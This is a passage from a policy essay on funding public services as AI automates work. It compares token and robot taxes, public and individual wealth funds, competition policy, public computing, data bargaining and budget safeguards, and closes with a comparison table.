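Some researchers would rather tax computing operations, which are easier to measure. Irwin and colleagues object that a developer could halve this tax by making its model twice as efficient, although the model would replace just as much human work. Their own tax has a similar weakness, because it is a percentage of the price of tokens. If competition halves that price, the tax on the same amount of work also halves.

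A token tax holds up fairly well if one developer withdraws, because its customers will probably buy from another, which will then owe the tax. The exception is when all the leading developers come from one country. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, and it could do the same to countries that tax tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries adopt the tax together, since the EU has passed technology laws that the United States opposed.

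### Robot taxes

A robot tax is meant to tax a machine's work about as much as a person's. Governments could charge companies that lay people off after automating, refuse deductions for the machines, or cut payroll taxes so that people cost less to employ.

It is hard to say who should pay a tax on automation. A supermarket that replaces ten cashiers with self-checkouts has automated their jobs, but a new supermarket that opens without cashiers has laid nobody off. A tax on layoffs would therefore favour new companies over old ones. A tax on each physical robot would miss the software that handles insurance claims.

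Economic theory supports robot taxes in some circumstances. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) cites a model by Guerreiro and colleagues in which a tax is worthwhile during a transition, while displaced workers cannot easily change jobs. In another model, by Thümmel, governments should subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they become cheap and inequality grows. There is little practical evidence. South Korea had what people called the first robot tax, but it worked through a tax credit for investment in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites a study which found that the policy might be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

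Robot taxes are also an awkward way to fund hospitals. A tax high enough to prevent automation would raise no money, and a government that relied on robot taxes for revenue would want automation to continue.

### Diversified funds and individual accounts

A government can put money from automation firms into a fund that owns shares in thousands of other companies. The automation firms can't take that money back, and losing one company hardly affects the fund's total value. Independent managers, like those at Norway's central bank, keep ministers from using the shares to reward or punish companies.

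How the fund gets its first money still matters, because a company that gives voluntarily can choose the amount and ask for something in return, which a taxpayer cannot do. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, prefer a compulsory tax paid in shares to the 5% stake that OpenAI might give voluntarily. Sanders's bill uses their framework.

The main difficulty is how large the fund would have to be. A fund that paid out 3% of its value a year would have to be worth about 2.8 times GDP to replace half of what the average OECD country raises from personal income tax and social security contributions.

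*Individual capital accounts* give each person investments of their own. Such accounts already exist but can hold only index funds. Anthropic proposes opening them to more Americans and letting them hold stakes in AI companies. It recommends this for a future with unemployment of about 5%. Anthropic sells shares, so it would benefit if more people could buy them.

Accounts give citizens the strongest claim of any design. A legislature can cut next year's dividend by leaving it out of the budget, but emptying people's accounts would mean taking their property, and they could sue. But the sums would be small. An account that started with $10,000 at birth and earned 4% a year after inflation would hold about $20,000 by the owner's eighteenth birthday, and could then pay about $800 a year. Paying $20,000 a year would require $500,000 per person.

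People could also lose the money in their accounts through bad luck or by selling too early, so accounts cannot replace a health service that treats whoever is ill. Accounts that held mainly AI shares would give politicians the same reason to be lenient with AI companies as a public fund of AI shares would.

### Funds tied to measured automation

Syed and colleagues propose a fund that would collect more as machines took over more work. Every AI agent and robot above a certain size would have a digital record naming its owner. An accounting system would estimate how much value came from people, AI, robots, data and other capital, and the owner would pay a percentage of the share from AI and robots.

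In one example, a delivery company replaces 70 of its 100 staff with AI dispatchers and delivery robots. It produces $1 million of value in a month, and the system attributes 55% of that, or $550,000, to the machines. After $50,000 in running costs is deducted, the company owes the charge on $500,000. The rate starts at 12%, rises by 5.6 percentage points because so many people lost their jobs, and falls by 5 points because the company retrained workers and reduced accidents. At the resulting rate of 12.6%, the company owes $63,000. Of this, $25,200 lowers payroll taxes for the remaining staff and $37,800 goes into a public wealth fund, which would pay for dividends, help for displaced workers, education and public services.

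If the 70 lost jobs had each paid $4,000 a month and the government had taxed the wages at 35%, it would have lost $98,000 a month in revenue. The charge would replace about two thirds of that, before counting any extra tax on profits.

The 55% attributed to machines is the weakest part of the plan. If a dispatcher and an AI system plan a route together and neither could have done it alone, no measurement can find a single correct split. If the system had attributed 45% to machines, the company would have owed $50,400, about a fifth less. Companies would have an incentive to argue for the lower figure, or to describe a layoff as helping the remaining staff work better. Syed and colleagues say their simulations show steadier revenue and less poverty than the present system, but they give no figures, and no government has tried the plan.

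Using the money to cut payroll taxes helps people keep their jobs, but it also makes the government rely less on workers' taxes and more on the machines' owners.

### Competition policy

All these designs accept that a few firms may earn most of the money, while competition policy tries to prevent that. Carvalho wants regulators to return to the original purpose of American antitrust law, which was to stop private companies from becoming powerful enough to threaten democracy. In recent decades, regulators have mainly asked whether a merger would harm consumers, for instance by raising prices.

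Carvalho also proposes that they measure control through chains of ownership. Suppose an investor owns 51% of a company worth $100 billion. That company owns 51% of ten others worth $10 billion each, and each of those owns 51% of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor controls companies with a combined value of $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30% of their profits. An index of market shares might not show this control at all if the companies were in different industries.

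The break-up of AT&T shows that a government can divide a dominant company without cutting off its customers. Competition also makes each firm easier to replace, so a firm has less leverage when it threatens to leave. But competition reduces the rents that a government could tax, and lower prices do little for people with no income. A government that broke up its automation firms would therefore still need a way to give people money. It would also face opposition, since Carvalho expects the AI industry to spend heavily on lobbying and lawyers.

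### Publicly owned computing capacity

A government with its own computers could keep a benefits office running if a supplier withdrew, and could test a company's models without relying on the company's machines. Carvalho describes new AI supercomputers in several countries, including Denmark's Gefion, and argues that US allies need AI systems under their own control.

These examples only partly support the argument. SoftBank in Japan and Scaleway in France are private companies, so their computers are domestic but not public. Several of the projects depend on Nvidia's chips. A public data centre would also become outdated within a few years unless the government kept paying for new machines.

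Public computers would help a country that relied on one AI company to run its clinics, but would do little for one that relied on the company to pay its pensions. Citizens would also need some control over the government running the computers, since it could use them for surveillance as easily as for health care.

### Collective bargaining over data

People who can no longer strike might still have information that AI companies want. Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users pool the rights to their data and let a trusted organization negotiate for them. The organization could ask for payment, limits on how companies use the data, or reports on that use.

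An AI company loses almost nothing if one journalist refuses to license her articles, but it may have no reliable source of local news if most of a country's journalists refuse together. Independent sellers who agree on a price can break antitrust law, so Vincent and colleagues want regulators to create *safe harbours*, rules defining which kinds of joint bargaining are legal.

The group also has to stop companies from taking the data without permission. Faivre and Cen note that a US court, in a case against Anthropic, held that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use. Where that is the law, authors can withhold much less. Developers may also need less human writing as they train models on problems whose answers can be checked.

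Vincent and colleagues mention promising early research on data-sharing groups, but their case is mostly theoretical. The income from these groups is likely to be modest for most people. If AI companies paid $500 million a year to a group of one million contributors, each would receive $500. Bargaining over data is more valuable as leverage than as income, since few other proposals give people without jobs anything to withhold.

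### Rules that protect the budget

A government that relies on any of these sources can limit the damage from losing a payer by capping how much of each payer's money it spends. It cannot easily stop one company from owing a large share of its tax. In the invented budget used earlier, three firms together pay 30 out of 100 each year. If the government could spend no more than 5 a year from each, it would save the other 15. After four years it would have 60 in reserve, enough to cover four more years of the same spending if all three firms stopped paying.

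This protection would require the government to spend 15% less from the start or raise other taxes. Politicians would also be tempted to break the rule, as Alaska's were with their reserve, but a fund as strict as Ireland's would stay closed in an emergency. A better rule would open the reserve automatically when revenue fell by a set amount and close it when revenue recovered.

Publishing contracts helps when a company supplies services or gets special terms. If a contract were published before the government signed it, voters could see that it fixed the company's tax rate for thirty years, and a rival could offer something better. The public would also need to know what happens to patients' records if the company leaves. Publication cannot help much if nobody else can provide the service.

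A *legal entitlement* lets a person sue the state if it fails to provide something. It needs stricter wording than Alaska's dividend formula, which turned out not to bind the state. Even a binding entitlement does not create revenue, so a government that must pay pensions may cut school budgets to fund them.

Funding an entitlement from the whole budget is safer than funding it from one tax. Faivre and Cen recommend earmarking AI taxes when the money is meant for particular people, citing California, which spends part of its tobacco tax on prevention programmes in schools. If people smoke less, those programmes lose revenue. That is tolerable for lessons about smoking, but a health service funded only by a token tax would have less money whenever AI sales fell.

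Governments should also separate the officials who regulate AI companies from those who manage public shares in them. The Cato Institute's Tad DeHaven points out in Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* that the federal government buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them. Sanders's bill would also put representatives of the fund's commission on each company's board and create what Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) calls an entirely new regulatory regime.

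With separate offices, a safety inspector wouldn't have to worry about the share price, but legislators would still have to consider both the safety law and the dividend. A regulator can also have a conflict of interest without owning shares. Faivre and Cen suggest using AI taxes to pay for oversight, much as fees from tobacco companies support tobacco regulation in the United States. If the regulator's budget grew with AI sales, it would lose money by restricting those sales. A fixed budget set by the legislature would avoid this.

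### Slower investment, profit shifting and political capture

Higher taxes on capital could slow the growth that is supposed to pay for public services. ITIF argues that they would reduce investment in AI and research, noting that American semiconductor companies spend 17.7% of their revenue on research and development. Irwin and colleagues accept that tax rates influence where innovative firms locate. The risk to investment is a good argument against taxing every new data centre, but a weaker one against taxing consumption, or economic rent if officials can identify it.

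Companies can also move profits by transferring patents and software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. To prevent this, Syed and colleagues would divide the tax among countries according to where a firm has users, revenue and physical operations. Their proposal works only if enough governments agree on the formula.

Political capture could undermine any of these designs, since the companies that would pay are already trying to influence who writes the rules. Common Dreams' *'As Toxic as AIPAC'* reports that Leading the Future, a political group that the AI industry supports, entered 2026 with $70 million. The figure comes from Demand Progress, whose political arm backs Casar's bill. Leading the Future's spending does not always succeed, and one Illinois candidate lost his primary even though the group spent over $1 million on him. A public fund could also be captured, because the party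 in power may want to use it to help friendly companies or its own supporters.

### Is it too early to act?

ITIF thinks governments should not redesign their taxes for a collapse in wages that may never come. It would rather they help workers use AI and move into new jobs. History gives this view some support. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that modern income taxes, the welfare state and value added taxes each came in response to a major economic change, sometimes late.

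But governments made many of those changes while they still needed their citizens as workers and soldiers. If automation removes that need, people who wait for proof that their wages have collapsed may by then have lost the power to demand a response. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass automation taxes before this happens. Carvalho wants them to act before AI's beneficiaries organize to defend their interests, and while nobody knows exactly who the winners will be. That uncertainty is already shrinking, as the industry's campaign spending shows.

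Voters have influence now. They favoured limits on data centres in 52 of 53 local ballot measures in November 2026, according to Akin. Ramzanali cites a survey in which 64% of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority in the Senate, while most other laws need more votes to overcome a filibuster.

The case for acting early is stronger for published contracts and separate regulators than for a heavy tax on computing equipment. The first two have few drawbacks even if wages never fall, but the tax could do harm if it came too soon. Korinek and Lockwood warn that some reforms would be counterproductive until AI systems become far more autonomous.

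A legislature can also pass a tax now that takes effect only when a warning sign appears. Casar's bill partly does this by tying its tax rate to unemployment. Anthropic also groups its proposals by the level of unemployment, and its chief executive has suggested funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*).

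Unemployment is an imperfect trigger for the tax. It could rise in an ordinary recession, or stay low while people gave up looking for work or accepted worse pay. Anthropic therefore recommends also watching wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income. A later legislature could still repeal the tax before it took effect, but it would have to do so openly, as people began to need the money.

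### The designs compared

The table assumes that each law works roughly as its supporters intend. The last three rows are measures against concentration, which would mostly work alongside a source of public money.

| Design | Can the payer withdraw? | Does the payer influence spending? | Does one payer dominate? | Does the regulator profit from leniency? | Do citizens keep an enforceable claim? |
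|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General profit tax | Partly, by moving profits or investment | Not directly | Possibly, if profits are concentrated | Yes, through higher revenue | Only to services guaranteed by law |
| General consumption tax | Hardly | No | No | Slightly | Only to services guaranteed by law |
| Token tax | Partly, through self-hosting or under-reporting | Not directly | Possibly, but customers can switch | Yes, if AI sales rise | Only to services guaranteed by law |
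| Robot tax | Partly, by relabelling or moving the work | Not directly | Depends how many firms automate | Yes, if automation increases | Only to services guaranteed by law |
| Diversified fund with independent managers | No, once the fund owns the assets | No | No | Slightly | Only if the law guarantees payments |
| Individual capital accounts | No, once people own the assets | No; the owner decides | No, if the accounts are diversified | Slightly, or more if they hold AI shares | Yes, as property, but its value can fall |
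| Fund tied to measured automation | Partly, by disputing the measurements | Not directly | Possibly, in the early years | Yes, until the fund diversifies | Only if the law guarantees payments |
| Competition policy | Yes, but rivals can replace it | Less than a monopolist could | Less likely | Sometimes, if monopoly profits bring in more tax | No new claim |
| Public computing capacity | Suppliers can, but existing machines keep running | Chip suppliers may | Possibly, among chip suppliers | Possibly, if the state sells AI services | Only to services guaranteed by law |
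| Collective bargaining over data | Yes, when a contract ends | Only through contract terms | Possibly, if there are few buyers | Little, unless the state shares the income | Yes, for members under the contract |
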